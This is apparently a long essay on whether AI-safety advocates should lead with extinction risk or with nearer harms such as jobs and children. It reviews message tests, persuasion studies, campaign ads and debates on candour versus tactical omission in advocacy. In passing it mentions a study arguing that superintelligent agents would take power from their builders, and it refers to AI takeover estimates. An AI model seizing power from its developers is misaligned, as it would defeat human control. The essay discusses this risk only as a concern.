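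Three messages are also a small sample of what could be said on a theme. One of the mental health messages read, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." It did so badly that it lowered the average for the whole theme, which would otherwise have been about zero. Three other messages about extinction might likewise have done better or worse. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that the theme mattered more than the style, but they also say that the small number of messages limits what they can conclude.

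The test had no control group of people who saw no message. It also did not measure whether the messages convinced anyone that AI threatens jobs, children or humanity. Respondents only predicted whether they would sign a petition or ring a representative, and people tend to overestimate how likely they are to do such things.

The test also predates the warnings from Anthropic's staff by almost a year. In September 2026, *Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026) described parents who wondered whether AI might end humanity before their children grew up. For these parents, extinction has become a worry about their children, so a test that treats extinction and children as competing themes may no longer describe how they think.

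### What extinction messages do to people who hear them

The alternative is to show people an argument about extinction and then ask what they think. Researchers have done this several times, though mostly before 2025, when fewer people had heard the argument. The levels of concern they measured are therefore out of date, but the differences between groups may be less so.

An early example is *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication to the American and Dutch Public* (Georgiadis, 2023), a study for the Existential Risk Observatory. Its 500 participants, 50 in each of ten surveys, estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century, both before and after reading an article or watching a video about the risk. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. There was no control group, so some of the rise may have come from participants giving the answer they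 thought the researcher wanted.

Johanna, who posted her Oxford master's dissertation results on the Effective Altruism Forum under her first name, used a stronger design. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to four groups. One group read nothing, and the other three each read a different version of an article explaining that powerful AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. The fearful version covered only the danger, the hopeful one stressed promising work on reducing it, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope.

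The fearful article raised perceptions of existential risk the most. On a scale from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high), 9% of its readers answered 7, compared with 2% of the control group, and the share answering 1 was a third of the control group's. The fearful article also increased support for a six-month pause in some AI development the most. All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. The hopeful one had the largest effect, apparently because readers found it more credible and thought after reading it that regulation could work, but the differences between the three articles were not statistically significant.

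These results count against the claim that people shut out reminders of death. Readers of the fearful article took the danger more seriously, wanted more done about it, and were slightly more likely than the control group to say they would read or talk about the subject in the next six months. However, readers found the fearful article less credible than the hopeful one. Johanna urges caution because she tested too many things without firm hypotheses and had trouble choosing her statistical methods. A commenter also pointed out that some other difference between the articles could explain the results, since she used only one article for each emotion.

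AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports less encouraging results from four polls of about 570 Americans in total. Participants estimated the chance that advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or lose most of its power. They then read one argument, rated how compelling it was, and estimated the chance again. The first poll listed counterarguments under each argument. Twenty-one people lowered their estimates, seven raised them and 12 kept them the same. AI Impacts then removed the counterarguments. In the main poll of 500 people, 20% raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% kept them the same, for an average increase of about 1.3 percentage points.

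One of the eleven arguments was a dummy that AI Impacts presented as a reason to think AI might threaten humanity, though its only claim was that AI could contribute a lot to music production. It was the third worst at raising estimates of the risk, but participants rated it the third most compelling. One participant rated an argument four out of five and cut their estimate from 26% to 0%. AI Impacts calls the exercise "small and scrappy", and a good part of the change in estimates may be noise. Estimates from people who used a slider changed more in both directions, presumably because it is hard to select the same number twice.

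The argument from expert opinion, on which campaigners rely heavily, was the least effective at raising estimates. A commenter suggested this was because the argument mentioned experts giving extinction a probability of, for example, 5%, while the median participant had started at 11%. A person who defers to experts should then lower their estimate. An advocate who quotes a survey of researchers to a frightened audience may therefore reassure them, though that is no reason to stop quoting the survey if it is good evidence.

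The result with counterarguments is more troubling for a candid advocate, since it suggests that presenting both sides might hurt her case more than presenting neither. But the result comes from 40 people, and the counterarguments went unanswered. At the March 2026 Harvard event inspired by *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a moderator put objections to Soares, the book's co-author, and he could reply. He spoke for about 13 minutes, followed by another 35 minutes of conversation and then audience questions.

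*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares the answers that 89 of about 180 attendees gave before and after the event. Their median estimate of existential risk, if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. The change was smaller than this suggests, because people chose from seven ranges and the median moved up by only one, from 40–60% to the next. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 chose the same range both times.

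Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. This could mean that the argument works best on people who cannot yet see what is wrong with it, or that experts had already taken it into account. A sample of ten experts is too small to tell which. The audience was self-selected, and 93% agreed beforehand that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. There was no control group, and Soares and the moderator wrote the paper. Like Georgiadis's participants, people in the hall may have felt they knew the right answer.

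These studies give little support to the idea that ordinary people cannot engage with extinction. When somebody explains the danger, people's average estimate of the risk usually goes up, though often not by much. The studies also don't contradict the ranking by Trippenbach and colleagues, because a message about extinction can persuade people and still rank below one about their jobs.

### Whether extinction crowds out present harms

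Some people who work on present harms also want advocates to stop talking about extinction, but because they think it takes attention from problems that already exist. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a well-known example, a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that dismissed existential-risk narratives as fearmongering and called for serious discussion of actual risks. If talking about extinction did take attention from present harms, Anna would have a reason to keep quiet about it for her nephew's sake.

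Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. One group read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, another read five about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, and a third read five about AI's benefits. A control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

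Headlines about existential risk made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, readers of those headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which just missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. The larger third experiment found no such effect. People in all groups thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

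This is much better evidence than the polls of a few hundred people, and Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses before collecting data. Their experiments also show why MaxDiff's forced choice matters. Someone rating each danger separately can worry more about extinction without worrying less about bias, but in MaxDiff one theme can score higher only if another scores lower.

But politics also involves forced choices. A committee with time for one hearing on AI before the summer must choose a subject, and a newspaper has one front page. A hearing on extinction could displace one on deepfakes even if the public remained just as worried about deepfakes as before. Hoes and Gilardi measured what people think after reading five headlines, so their study doesn't fully address the *Nature* editorial, which was at least partly about what institutions do.

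Their article also focuses on whether talk of extinction distracts people from nearer harms. Clara would want to know whether talk of nearer harms distracts them from extinction. If she persuades a million people that chatbots are bad for teenagers, they might become more likely to support limits on superintelligence, or they might decide that the AI problem is about teenagers and consider it solved once age limits pass.

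### From age limits to audits

Trippenbach and colleagues take that danger seriously. They hope that separate worries about AI will merge into a broad political agenda, as air quality, biodiversity and energy security merged into "the environment". Politicians who face complaints from parents, workers and patients might then pass general measures, including safety tests before release, independent audits, liability for developers, transparency rules and protection for whistleblowers. All of these could later apply to catastrophic risks.

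Trippenbach and colleagues say plainly that this will not happen by itself. A campaign could stall at what they call shallow interventions, such as age restrictions on chatbots, or provoke opponents into dismissing the whole subject as a moral panic. They want campaigners to present each harm as evidence that AI needs governing more generally. Anna might regard the age restrictions as a victory and stop campaigning. Trippenbach and colleagues would consider that a failure, so their interest is not quite the same as hers.

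Arguing from other harms is most plausible as a strategy for advocates who want testing and audits. A law that gives inspectors access to models before release creates expertise and legal powers that a government could use for other purposes. The strategy is much less plausible for advocates who want to halt development. The harm done by a chatbot doesn't imply that nobody should build a superintelligence, and a company could comply with every rule on teenagers while building one. The most worrying systems may also never be released to the public, so a law about consumer products could fail to cover them.

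Anyone who reads the paper learns that the strategy is a stepping stone. The paper names its writers, and the Centre for Future Generations summarises it on its website in *From catastrophic to concrete*. But its main audience is colleagues. A footnote addressed to readers in the AI safety community reads, "We were all moved to action by the early warnings of mortal danger". A parent who later sees an advertisement about chatbots will not have read that footnote, and will learn what moved the campaigners only if the advertisement includes this or somebody tells her.

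### What campaigners advise one another

PauseAI, which campaigns to pause the development of the most powerful AI systems, gives its members nearly the opposite advice. Its *Communication Strategy* includes the rule "No tactical self-censorship". It says that some organisations hide how worried they are, or do not ask for the policies they think necessary, because they fear losing credibility. PauseAI refuses to do the same because "if we all do, no-one is left to speak the truth".

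PauseAI's members can still talk about jobs. They should say that deepfakes, job losses, surveillance and misinformation are already doing harm, that more powerful AI will make them worse, and that this is a reason to pause. The nearer harms then support the pause that PauseAI wants, and listeners won't mistake the group for a trade union. Ben could use the same approach with the legislator.

Some of PauseAI's other advice fits the experiments less well. It tells members to defer to experts and show people the surveys, but this was the least effective argument in the AI Impacts polls. Its advice to inspire hope does fit Johanna's finding that readers support regulation partly because they think it can work. PauseAI also tells members to emphasise uncertainty, appeal to the precautionary principle, and avoid saying that AI will take over. A member who thinks catastrophe is likely would have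 to understate that view to follow this advice, which seems inconsistent with the rule against self-censorship.

The Center for Humane Technology's *AI and the 2026 U.S. Midterms*, a guide for candidates, is closer to what Trippenbach and colleagues recommend. It covers five problems, from job losses to AI's effects on children and teenagers, and suggests ways to discuss them that appeal to voters. It reports that three in four Americans worry about AI replacing jobs and that seven in ten oppose a data centre in their area. The Center was campaigning about social media and young people before chatbots became popular, so these are probably its own reasons for concern about AI. If Clara copied a paragraph from the guide into her speech, she would be using those reasons as a pretext.

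Other groups still put extinction first. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) describes a gathering in Berkeley where people who usually make videos about romance novels, climate change or technology tips learned to tell their followers that rogue AI could wipe out humankind. If their videos and the advertisements about jobs reach similar audiences, comparing the results might be more informative than another survey.

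### Two campaigns in 2026

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the call to prohibit superintelligence, has also run an $8 million advertising campaign about nearer harms, called Protect What's Human. Cardinal & Pine's *NC ad campaign calls for AI regulations to protect what's human* (2026) reports that the advertisements began on 9 February 2026 in North Carolina, Iowa, Michigan, Kentucky and Maine, with $1.2 million going to North Carolina. The advertisements urged state lawmakers to adopt "commonsense safety standards" before it was too late.

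*Protect what's human* (Combs 2026) describes two of the advertisements, which use the two winning themes from the message test. In one, a narrator wonders whether the next generation will have the friends, teachers and first dates that shaped their parents, and says that machines cannot raise children. In the other, the narrator says "our hands built America" and that those hands must build what comes next. Neither narrator mentions extinction or superintelligence in the passages Combs quotes. Megan Garcia, whose son killed himself after talking at length with a chatbot, also endorsed the campaign. She sued Google and Character.AI, which later settled.

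Such arguments are not necessarily a pretext. In *FLI launches multimillion dollar nationwide AI regulation campaign*, the Future of Life Institute's chief executive, Anthony Aguirre, accuses technology companies of designing AI "not to help us, but to replace us". Someone who thinks this way may see a chatbot that replaces a friend, a machine that replaces a worker and a superintelligence that replaces human control as parts of one problem. The institute also discloses its larger aim. It says in its list of projects that the campaign is meant to keep AI "safe and under our control", and the same list includes the statement on superintelligence and a study in which Aguirre argues that superintelligent agents would take power from the people who build them.

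A viewer in Iowa who looked up the sponsor would find all this in a few minutes. Most viewers do not look up sponsors, and those who do not might reasonably think the group's largest worry was screen time. So the campaign seems to fall somewhere between a shared interest and a disclosed stepping stone, because few of the people it concerns will see the disclosure. One more sentence in the advertisement would have fixed that, though it is unclear how much less appealing the advertisement would have been.

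The second case is Public First Action, a nonprofit that calls for AI safety rules and is partly funded by Anthropic. Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026) reports that the group sent candidates a questionnaire about transparency, protecting children and effects on the workforce. Its stated agenda therefore already mixed nearer harms with more general oversight. By the end of June, the group said it had raised $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). It works with three political action committees, which can spend unlimited sums on advertising if they stay independent of the candidates. Defending Our Values supports Republicans, Jobs and Democracy supports Democrats, and the third supports both.

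Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, analysed more than 300 online video campaigns before the November 2026 midterm elections. The committees funded by Public First Action ran ads that appeared to support or criticise President Trump, depending on the intended voters. In Texas, Defending Our Values backed the Republican Carlos De La Cruz, and Jobs and Democracy backed the Democrat Colin Allred. Neither of the ads Koltai shows for them mentions AI. Leading the Future, the rival network that opposes AI rules it thinks would constrain innovation, did much the same with $125 million in funding.

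These advertisements are about candidates' views on Trump, not about any harm from AI, even a nearer one. The organisation praises one candidate to Trump's supporters and another to his opponents, so it cannot have chosen both for their views on him. By the definition above, the advertisements are a pretext. In their defence, few voters expect an election advertisement to explain why somebody paid for it. But the committee's name, Jobs and Democracy, suggests that its sponsors have fairly specific concerns, and a voter who relied on the name would not think of AI safety.

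### What the tests leave out

An advocate who has thirty seconds with a stranger has some reason to talk about jobs or children. Trippenbach and colleagues found that people prefer those messages, and Hoes and Gilardi found that people think immediate harms are more likely than catastrophic ones. If she wants listeners to take extinction seriously, she will probably have to mention it, and the experiments suggest that this raises concern slightly without reducing concern about anything else. There is less evidence about what people do after hearing these messages.

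| Study | Compares with people who saw no message | Measures belief about the risk | Measures action | Reveals the sponsor's main concern afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trippenbach and colleagues | No | No | No, asks what would prompt it | No |
| Georgiadis | No | Yes | No | No |
| Johanna | Yes | Yes | No, asks about intentions | No |
| AI Impacts | No, uses a dummy argument | Yes | No | No |
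| *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* | No | Yes | No | No |
| Hoes and Gilardi | Yes | Yes | A petition, among 19 outcomes | No |

None of them measures whether people still trust an advocate after learning what mainly worries her. Clara's approach depends more on that trust than on anything in the rankings. A message about teenagers might win her more signatures than Ben's at first, but she could lose more than that lead if a reporter finds her posts about extinction. She might also lose none, if parents want the age limits regardless of who is asking. The experiments on paltering give some reason to expect anger, but they involved buyers and sellers, not campaigners.

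Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by randomly showing people an advertisement about jobs, the same advertisement with a sentence saying that its sponsor's greatest fear is extinction, or one about extinction alone. A week later, they could tell everyone what the sponsor fears most and ask whether they still believe the claims about jobs, would sign a petition, and would listen to the sponsor again. Including some legislative staff would be useful, because they meet the same advocates year after year and have more chances than television viewers to find out what the advocates left out.

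## Whether advocates may use reasons that are not their own

Suppose parents went on trusting Clara after they learned that she fears extinction more than chatbots. Her approach would have worked, but some people would still say she had treated the legislator badly, while others would say she did what any competent lobbyist does. Almost nobody on either side defends outright lies. They disagree about how freely an advocate may choose reasons to suit her listener, and how much she has to tell him about her own reasons.

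### Fitting the reason to the listener

The usual defence of letting advocates use reasons that are not their own has three premises. People care about different things, so no single reason will motivate all of them. A reason can be a good one for the listener even if it never motivated the speaker. And a vote can settle what the government does without settling why people wanted it. On this view, an advocate who gives trade unionists a sound argument about jobs, and generals a sound argument about cyberattacks, has harmed nobody.

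The first premise is plainly true, and the second is true as long as the advocate accepts the argument herself. A doctor who gave up bacon out of concern for pigs can still advise a patient to give it up for his heart. The third premise is weaker. A legislator who votes for a bill also has to defend it, amend it and decide what to trade away, and how he does so depends on what he thinks the bill is for. The defence is therefore weaker when the advocate plans to seek further measures later than when the bill gives her everything she wants.

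Political philosophers have asked a similar question about religion. Rawls thought citizens should be able to justify basic laws to one another with "public reasons", which people of any faith could accept. He also allowed "reasoning from conjecture", in which a speaker argues from beliefs she does not share. For example, an atheist might try to show a devout neighbour that his scripture supports religious toleration. Rawls required the speaker to tell her listener that she does not hold the premises.

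Schwartzman (2012), in *The Ethics of Reasoning from Conjecture*, develops the idea as a way for liberals to reason with citizens who do not accept public reason, and answers three objections: that the practice is insincere, that it is a kind of cultural imperialism, and that outsiders lack the authority to say what someone else's doctrine implies. The advocate who argues from the legislator's own estimate of 1 in 200, and adds that hers is 1 in 5, is reasoning from conjecture in Rawls's sense. Disclosing her own estimate answers the objection that she is insincere.

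It does not deal with the third, because she may be wrong about what her listener believes. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares describes urging the other guests at a dinner with an elected official to speak their minds. Their boldest claim was that future AIs might help Iran work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence might wipe everyone out, and that this could begin "in as little as three years". The guests had chosen a modest argument to suit a sceptic, but the official was not sceptical.

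### Hypocrisy that improves the bargain

The political theorist Jon Elster offers a more surprising defence of insincere reasons. In *L'usage stratégique de l'argumentation* (2005), the French translation of a 1995 essay, he compares the convention that wrote the American constitution in 1787 with the French assembly of 1789–91. He assumes for the sake of argument that the delegates cared only about their own interests, and asks why they argued at all when they could have threatened one another, traded favours or voted.

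He finds five reasons. Opponents give way more readily to someone who seems to be acting on principle. The language of the public interest makes it harder for voters to find out who really benefits. Delegates with nothing at stake will respond only to general reasons. People who appeal openly to self-interest break a social norm and are punished for it. An argument from fairness lets the losing side save face.

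Using this language limits what the hypocrite can gain. If the rich propose a tax cut for themselves alone and claim that it will help everyone, people become suspicious because the argument suits the rich so well. The rich do better to propose a smaller cut that also covers some poorer taxpayers. The principle has to be far enough from their interest for others to accept it, but close enough that they still benefit. Elster thinks the powerful therefore tend to end up with less than they could have got by bargaining, and calls this the "civilizing force of hypocrisy". Damele applies the idea to the Italian constitution in *Argumentative Hypocrisy and Constituent Debates*.

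One of Elster's examples shows how weak the force can be. In the 1920s Yale wanted fewer Jewish students but did not want to announce a quota, so it adopted a policy of geographical diversity, which reduced admissions from New York. The policy was a little fairer than a quota because it could help a Jewish applicant from Milwaukee, but it still did most of what Yale wanted.

The argument also applies poorly to an advocate who fears extinction. Elster's hypocrites replace a private interest with a public reason, which pulls their proposals towards the common good. The advocate already has a public reason and replaces it with one closer to her listener's interests, so there are no particular grounds to expect a better bill. Elster's argument fits a company better, because a firm that cites safety to burden its rivals has to propose rules that would plausibly make somebody safer.

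Elster adds that pretending to argue from principle helps a speaker only if listeners believe that some speakers are sincere and cannot tell which. If he is right, an advocate who uses a pretext relies on trust that candid advocates earned, and each time a pretext is exposed, people trust candid advocates less.

### The argument from stakes

Soares says people regularly tell him that he is an idealist trying to escape a trade-off between honesty and effectiveness. The trade-off seems hardest to escape when the stakes are greatest. An advocate may conclude that candour is dispensable if they accept three claims: that AI might kill billions of people, that a misleading argument would sometimes do more to prevent this than a candid one, and that the duty to be candid gives way when enough lives are at risk.

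Most people accept some version of the third claim, since hardly anyone thinks you must tell a murderer where his victim is hiding. But someone who lies to a murderer can see the danger, while the advocate has an uncertain forecast. She would also be deceiving a legislator who, unlike the murderer, has done nothing wrong and whose trust and help she will want again.

The expected-value case for deception is also weaker than it first appears. Suppose the advocate puts the risk at 20%, and a bill would remove 1% of that risk. With eight billion people alive, passing the bill would save 16 million lives in expectation. If misleading the legislator raises the bill's chance of passing by one percentage point, it saves 160,000 lives in expectation, which seems enough to justify almost any deception.

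Now suppose there is a 10% chance that somebody exposes her, and that exposure would lower the chance of passing a later, stronger measure by five percentage points. If the later measure would remove 20% of the risk, it would save 320 million lives in expectation. The expected loss from the deception is then 10% × 5% × 320 million, or 1.6 million lives, which is ten times what the deception gained.

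These numbers are invented, and different ones would reverse the result. But the billions of lives appear on both sides of the comparison, so their number alone cannot settle it. The argument is strongest when the advocate is sure that this is the last vote before the catastrophe, because she then has no future trust to lose. However, campaigners for all sorts of causes believe the same about the next vote.

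Permission to mislead when the stakes are high also cannot be limited to people who happen to be right. Someone who thinks abortion kills millions of children can use the same argument, and so can someone who thinks a halt to AI would kill ten million people by delaying a cure. A legislator who knows that advocates feel free to mislead him in such cases will discount what they say about the dangers that worry them most. According to Baranowski, in *How to Do Things with Justice*, Rawls worried about a similar decline, in which citizens begin to doubt one another's sincerity as well as dispute one another's beliefs, until moral reasoning breaks down altogether.

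### "Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy"

Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, an AI safety company, make the angriest case for candour in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023). They say they had far too often met this line of thought: stopping progress towards AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI about as capable as people at most tasks) would be great but is infeasible, so I will advocate what is feasible. If I sound extreme, people will take me less seriously on the feasible things, so I will be tactical about what I say, while avoiding outright lies.

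Leahy and Alfour reply that hiding your beliefs in ways that predictably lead people to believe false things is lying, whatever your intentions. Their main example is the support many safety researchers gave to responsible scaling policies, under which a company promises to add protections or pause as its models become more dangerous. They claim that many of these supporters privately thought all AGI progress should already have stopped but kept quiet to gain influence, which they call "lying for personal gain".

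Several of the dozens of replies to the post dispute its definition. A colleague of Christiano, whom the post criticises by name, wrote that most people would not call this kind of concealment lying, which seems right. On Leahy and Alfour's definition, an atheist who gives a reading at a religious funeral is a liar if the mourners assume she believes it. But correcting the label does not excuse the concealment, particularly for anyone who agrees with Saul that misleading people is generally no better than lying to them.

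Other replies dispute whether the supporters were hiding anything. Christiano wrote that he often says the risk would be lower if developers built AI later and more slowly, and usually adds that this seems costly and politically difficult. Another commenter said that many of the people under attack think policies short of a pause could bring the risk below 10%, so they do not hold the belief they supposedly conceal. A third said he would press a magic button to stop all AGI progress for 50 years, but did not think it very important to get everyone to say so publicly. He could consistently oppose an actual pause, which would lack the button's perfect enforcement.

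A commenter on Soares's post who leans towards a 25% risk writes that they cannot honestly say "this is ridiculous and should stop", because a movement to stop AI could make many possible futures worse, much as Iranian leftists who wanted the Shah gone did not get the successor they hoped for. Candid advocates will therefore not all say the same thing, and a moderate message does not prove that an advocate is hiding a radical one.

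"Personal gain" is the weakest part of the charge. A commenter objected that a person may acquire influence without wanting it for herself. Alfour answered that some instrumental actions, such as raising standards of reasoning, help everyone, while others, such as making money, favour the person who takes them, whatever her final goals. One useful suggestion from the exchange is to demand unusually high confidence before doing something that normally counts as wrong and also benefits you.

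### Allies who speak plainly

Leahy and Alfour are more persuasive about the harm that silence does to other advocates. Politicians and others had told them many times that they were a minority voice, and that most of the AI safety community saw an acceptable way to continue development. Suppose 60 of 100 advocates privately think development should stop, but only five say so. A legislator who hears from all 100 will reasonably take the five for a fringe. The other 55 may each have gained a little credibility by sounding moderate, but together, even if none of them lied, they have made it hard to believe that most advocates think development should stop.

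But candour also carries risks for the speaker, and other advocates sometimes increase them. According to a commenter on Leahy and Alfour's post, the campaign group Control AI, whose director also worked at Conjecture, sent a truck around London's Parliament Square with a video of Christiano giving his estimates of the risk, including a 10–20% chance of an AI takeover. A message on the back of the truck attacked responsible scaling. Readers disagreed about whether the video was an attack on Christiano or a use of his authority. Either way, a researcher who saw it might decide it is safer never to give a numerical estimate.

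### What the listener is owed

Some arguments for candour do not depend on its consequences for the movement. A legislator must judge for himself, and if the advocate leaves out her main reason, he cannot examine it. He cannot ask where her 20% estimate comes from or tell her about any flaw he finds in it. By leaving the reason out, she has in effect decided for him that he would not have judged it well.

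The profile *Micah J. Schwartzman* explains that his work on public reason starts from the idea that a state is legitimate only if citizens and officials give public justifications for their political and legal decisions. If a law's supporters do not accept the justification they give for it, the people who have to live under it have not really heard why it exists. This concern applies more strongly to legislators and judges, who use the state's power, than to campaigners, who only ask them to use it.

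Motives can also matter when the argument is respectable. In *Motive Matters*, Michael Neblo imagines a man who opposes affirmative action because he dislikes black people. Reasonable people disagree about affirmative action, and he may repeat their arguments word for word, but without the dislike he would not oppose it, or not as strongly. Neblo distinguishes disagreeing *for* good reasons from disagreeing *with* good reasons. An advocate who hides a fear of extinction is hiding something less shameful, but the example shows why a listener may want to know a speaker's motive even after checking her argument.

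None of this requires her to tell the legislator everything she believes. She could say in one sentence what worries her most, and the legislator could then decide whether to ask more.

### The view from Washington

Soon after the post appeared, Olivia Jimenez and Oliver Habryka discussed, in *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, which omissions they could accept. Habryka runs LessWrong, the forum where much of this argument takes place. Jimenez once held views much like Leahy and Alfour's and worked at Conjecture for about half a year, but she became more sympathetic to tactful advocates after she moved to Washington.

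Jimenez had heard second-hand that one congressional office took someone less seriously after the person mentioned existential risk. Other staffers had told her, without citing specific evidence, that the subject would be poorly received. Time was also a problem, because many steps separate the idea of an AI takeover from the policy under discussion. She was often tempted to mention extinction briefly and move on to terrorists, foreign adversaries and bioweapons, which are also real dangers and are closer to what officials already think about.

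She thought this habit misled people about what advocates consider important and also struck a misleading tone. A speaker who says that AI has immense potential and immense risks, and that policy should balance the two, does not sound like someone who thinks everybody might die. Officials may then put "catastrophic risk" into a press release without taking a 10% chance of it seriously.

Habryka had the same trouble explaining his work to contractors and donors, and did not blame anyone for skipping a long explanation, but he objected to active concealment. He had heard from several people that members of the effective altruism movement in Washington recruited one another into policy jobs while asking everyone to keep quiet about how well they knew each other. He thought the public had a right to be curious about such ties after the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder,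 Sam Bankman-Fried, had lobbied effectively in Washington and was close to the movement. He feared that if outsiders discovered a hidden network with that much influence, they would treat everyone connected with it as a suspect.

Jimenez sorted the cases differently. She disliked people saying there was "some chance of catastrophe" when they thought it overwhelmingly likely, and asking everyone to avoid journalists. She leaned towards accepting silence about extinction in meetings where people's views were too far apart to reconcile. She decided to answer honestly when asked about ties to effective altruism and never to ask friends to play down a connection, but felt free not to bring it up herself.

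They also disagreed about what had changed views in Washington. Habryka tentatively suggested that policy specialists had spent years urging people not to talk publicly about existential risk, and that views began to shift when others ignored them and published open letters. Jimenez doubted that anyone could have done this without a backlash before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and Habryka conceded that she might be right. Both were glad that Politico had written about the movement's network in Washington. Jimenez thought the exposure had so far done very little to block anyone's work, which suggests that some of the secrecy had been unnecessary.

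People who criticize tact in advocacy can also practice it. Habryka says that Alfour once pressed LessWrong quite hard to delete comments critical of OpenAI, arguing that they would make diplomacy with the company harder. Jimenez had heard a somewhat different account from Conjecture.

### SB 1047

Advocates of candour and of tact have argued in most detail over California's SB 1047, the AI safety bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. Soares advised friends among its drafters to say explicitly that AI threatens extinction and to write rules that addressed the threat, but they did not. By his account, the first drafts had "the faintest of teeth", the legislature removed them, and what remained more or less required companies to file annual safety reports. This undersells the bill a little, since it also required developers to be able to shut a model down, as Druzin and colleagues note.

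One of the drafters took the veto as proof that Soares's advice had been wrong, arguing that the bill was slightly too controversial and a weaker one might have passed. Soares concluded instead that the message had not got through. He cites Senator Ted Cruz, who said regulation would put the United States behind China, and J.D. Vance, who said it would "entrench the tech incumbents". Soares thinks politicians saw the bill as an attempt at regulatory capture, in which established firms shape rules to burden smaller rivals. He believes the bill's mildness encouraged this suspicion, because supporters who really thought everyone might die would be expected to ask for more than annual reports.

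A drafter could answer that by saying that the danger is enormous and this is as much as the legislature will pass. People often ask for less than they want, and it looks suspicious only when they don't say that they want more. Soares's complaint is therefore a stronger objection to the silence than to the modest bill. An advocate can follow the first two steps of the reasoning that Leahy and Alfour describe, and ask for what is feasible, without taking the later ones.

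Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety group Redwood Research, replied that a more restrictive bill would have been easier to attack and less likely to pass. He could not see who would have switched to supporting it, and said that the AI companies and investors who had lobbied against the actual bill, and probably persuaded Newsom, surely would not have. Soares said he had no strong view on this. He recalled telling the drafters that his version would be less likely to pass but would have a better effect on public debate, and admitted that he might be remembering this in a way that flattered him.

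Soares and Shlegeris largely agree about the vote on SB 1047 but disagree about what shaped opinion afterward. Soares thinks the bill led people to believe that serious politicians do not talk about extinction and that safety reports would mostly solve the problem. Shlegeris thinks opinion in Washington shifted almost entirely because AI became more capable. Soares answers that congressional staff were already receptive when he began meeting them in the summer of 2023. Nobody can rerun the period with a bolder bill to test these explanations, and both may be partly true.

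Soares's evidence for candour mostly concerns the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Of the seven national security professionals they asked for endorsements, five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one said they had no time. But most elected officials declined to comment, and when Soares wrote, none of the members of Congress who had praised the book privately would do so publicly. The drafter said the endorsements were "slightly breaking" a model of what Washington would tolerate, but added that candour might have worked better in 2025 than it would have in 2023.

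In the comments, Soares breaks his position into separate claims, which his evidence supports to very different degrees.

| Soares's claim | Evidence | How far it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Advocates often talk about a concern other than the one that moves them | The dinner, and Jimenez's account of her own temptation | It happens, but nobody has counted how often |
| Listeners are often willing to hear the real concern | The official at the dinner, the endorsements | Some influential people were, mostly in private |
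| Voicing it as if it were shameful is not a fair test | Soares's impressions | Plausible but untested |
| Time spent on other concerns is time lost | The dinner | One evening |
| Talk of other concerns confuses people | The remarks by Cruz and Vance | They fit the claim, but both men had other grounds for objecting |
| It turns potential allies into opponents | The same remarks | Very little |
| It makes listeners suspicious | None of the politicians he quotes says so | Soares's inference |
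| Advocates mistake their own discomfort for a likely bad reception | The drafter's surprise at the endorsements | One person underestimated support in 2025 |

Vance's later comments make the fifth claim harder to judge. After he read *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, an interviewer asked him whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause too. Soares counts this as progress because Vance was finally discussing the real danger. Vance's answer also shows that a politician can understand the danger and still raise the objection that Cruz raised to ordinary regulation.

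This evidence shows that tactful advocates were too pessimistic about some of their listeners, but it does not establish Soares's overall conclusion that talking about more palatable concerns is a grave mistake. The message tests, in which extinction came last, are evidence against that conclusion for the general public, and a different official might have responded differently to the dinner guests.

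### Schneider's "double ethical bind"

Climate scientists had a similar argument decades earlier. In October 1989, *Discover* magazine quoted the atmospheric scientist Stephen Schneider on the conflict between being effective and being honest. As *An Inclusive Litany* (1994) reproduces the statement, he began by saying that scientists in effect promise to tell "the truth, the whole truth, and nothing but", with all the doubts and caveats. He added that they are also human beings who want to reduce the risk of disastrous climate change, and that they need broad support to do so.

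In the text given in ClimateSight's *The Schneider Quote* (2009), Schneider says that winning support means getting a lot of media coverage, so scientists have to offer "scary scenarios", make simplified, dramatic statements and say little about their doubts. He calls this a "double ethical bind" that no formula can solve. He says each scientist has to decide "what the right balance is between being effective and being honest", and he hopes that means being both.

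Critics tended to quote the middle of Schneider's statement. A Detroit newspaper attacked him in an editorial. DeSmog reproduces a version that the economist Julian Simon used in 1996, which includes a remark in square brackets that Schneider had not made, "Scientists should consider stretching the truth". In a reply published by the American Physical Society that year, Schneider complained that vested interests kept using partial quotations to claim that he advocated exaggeration.

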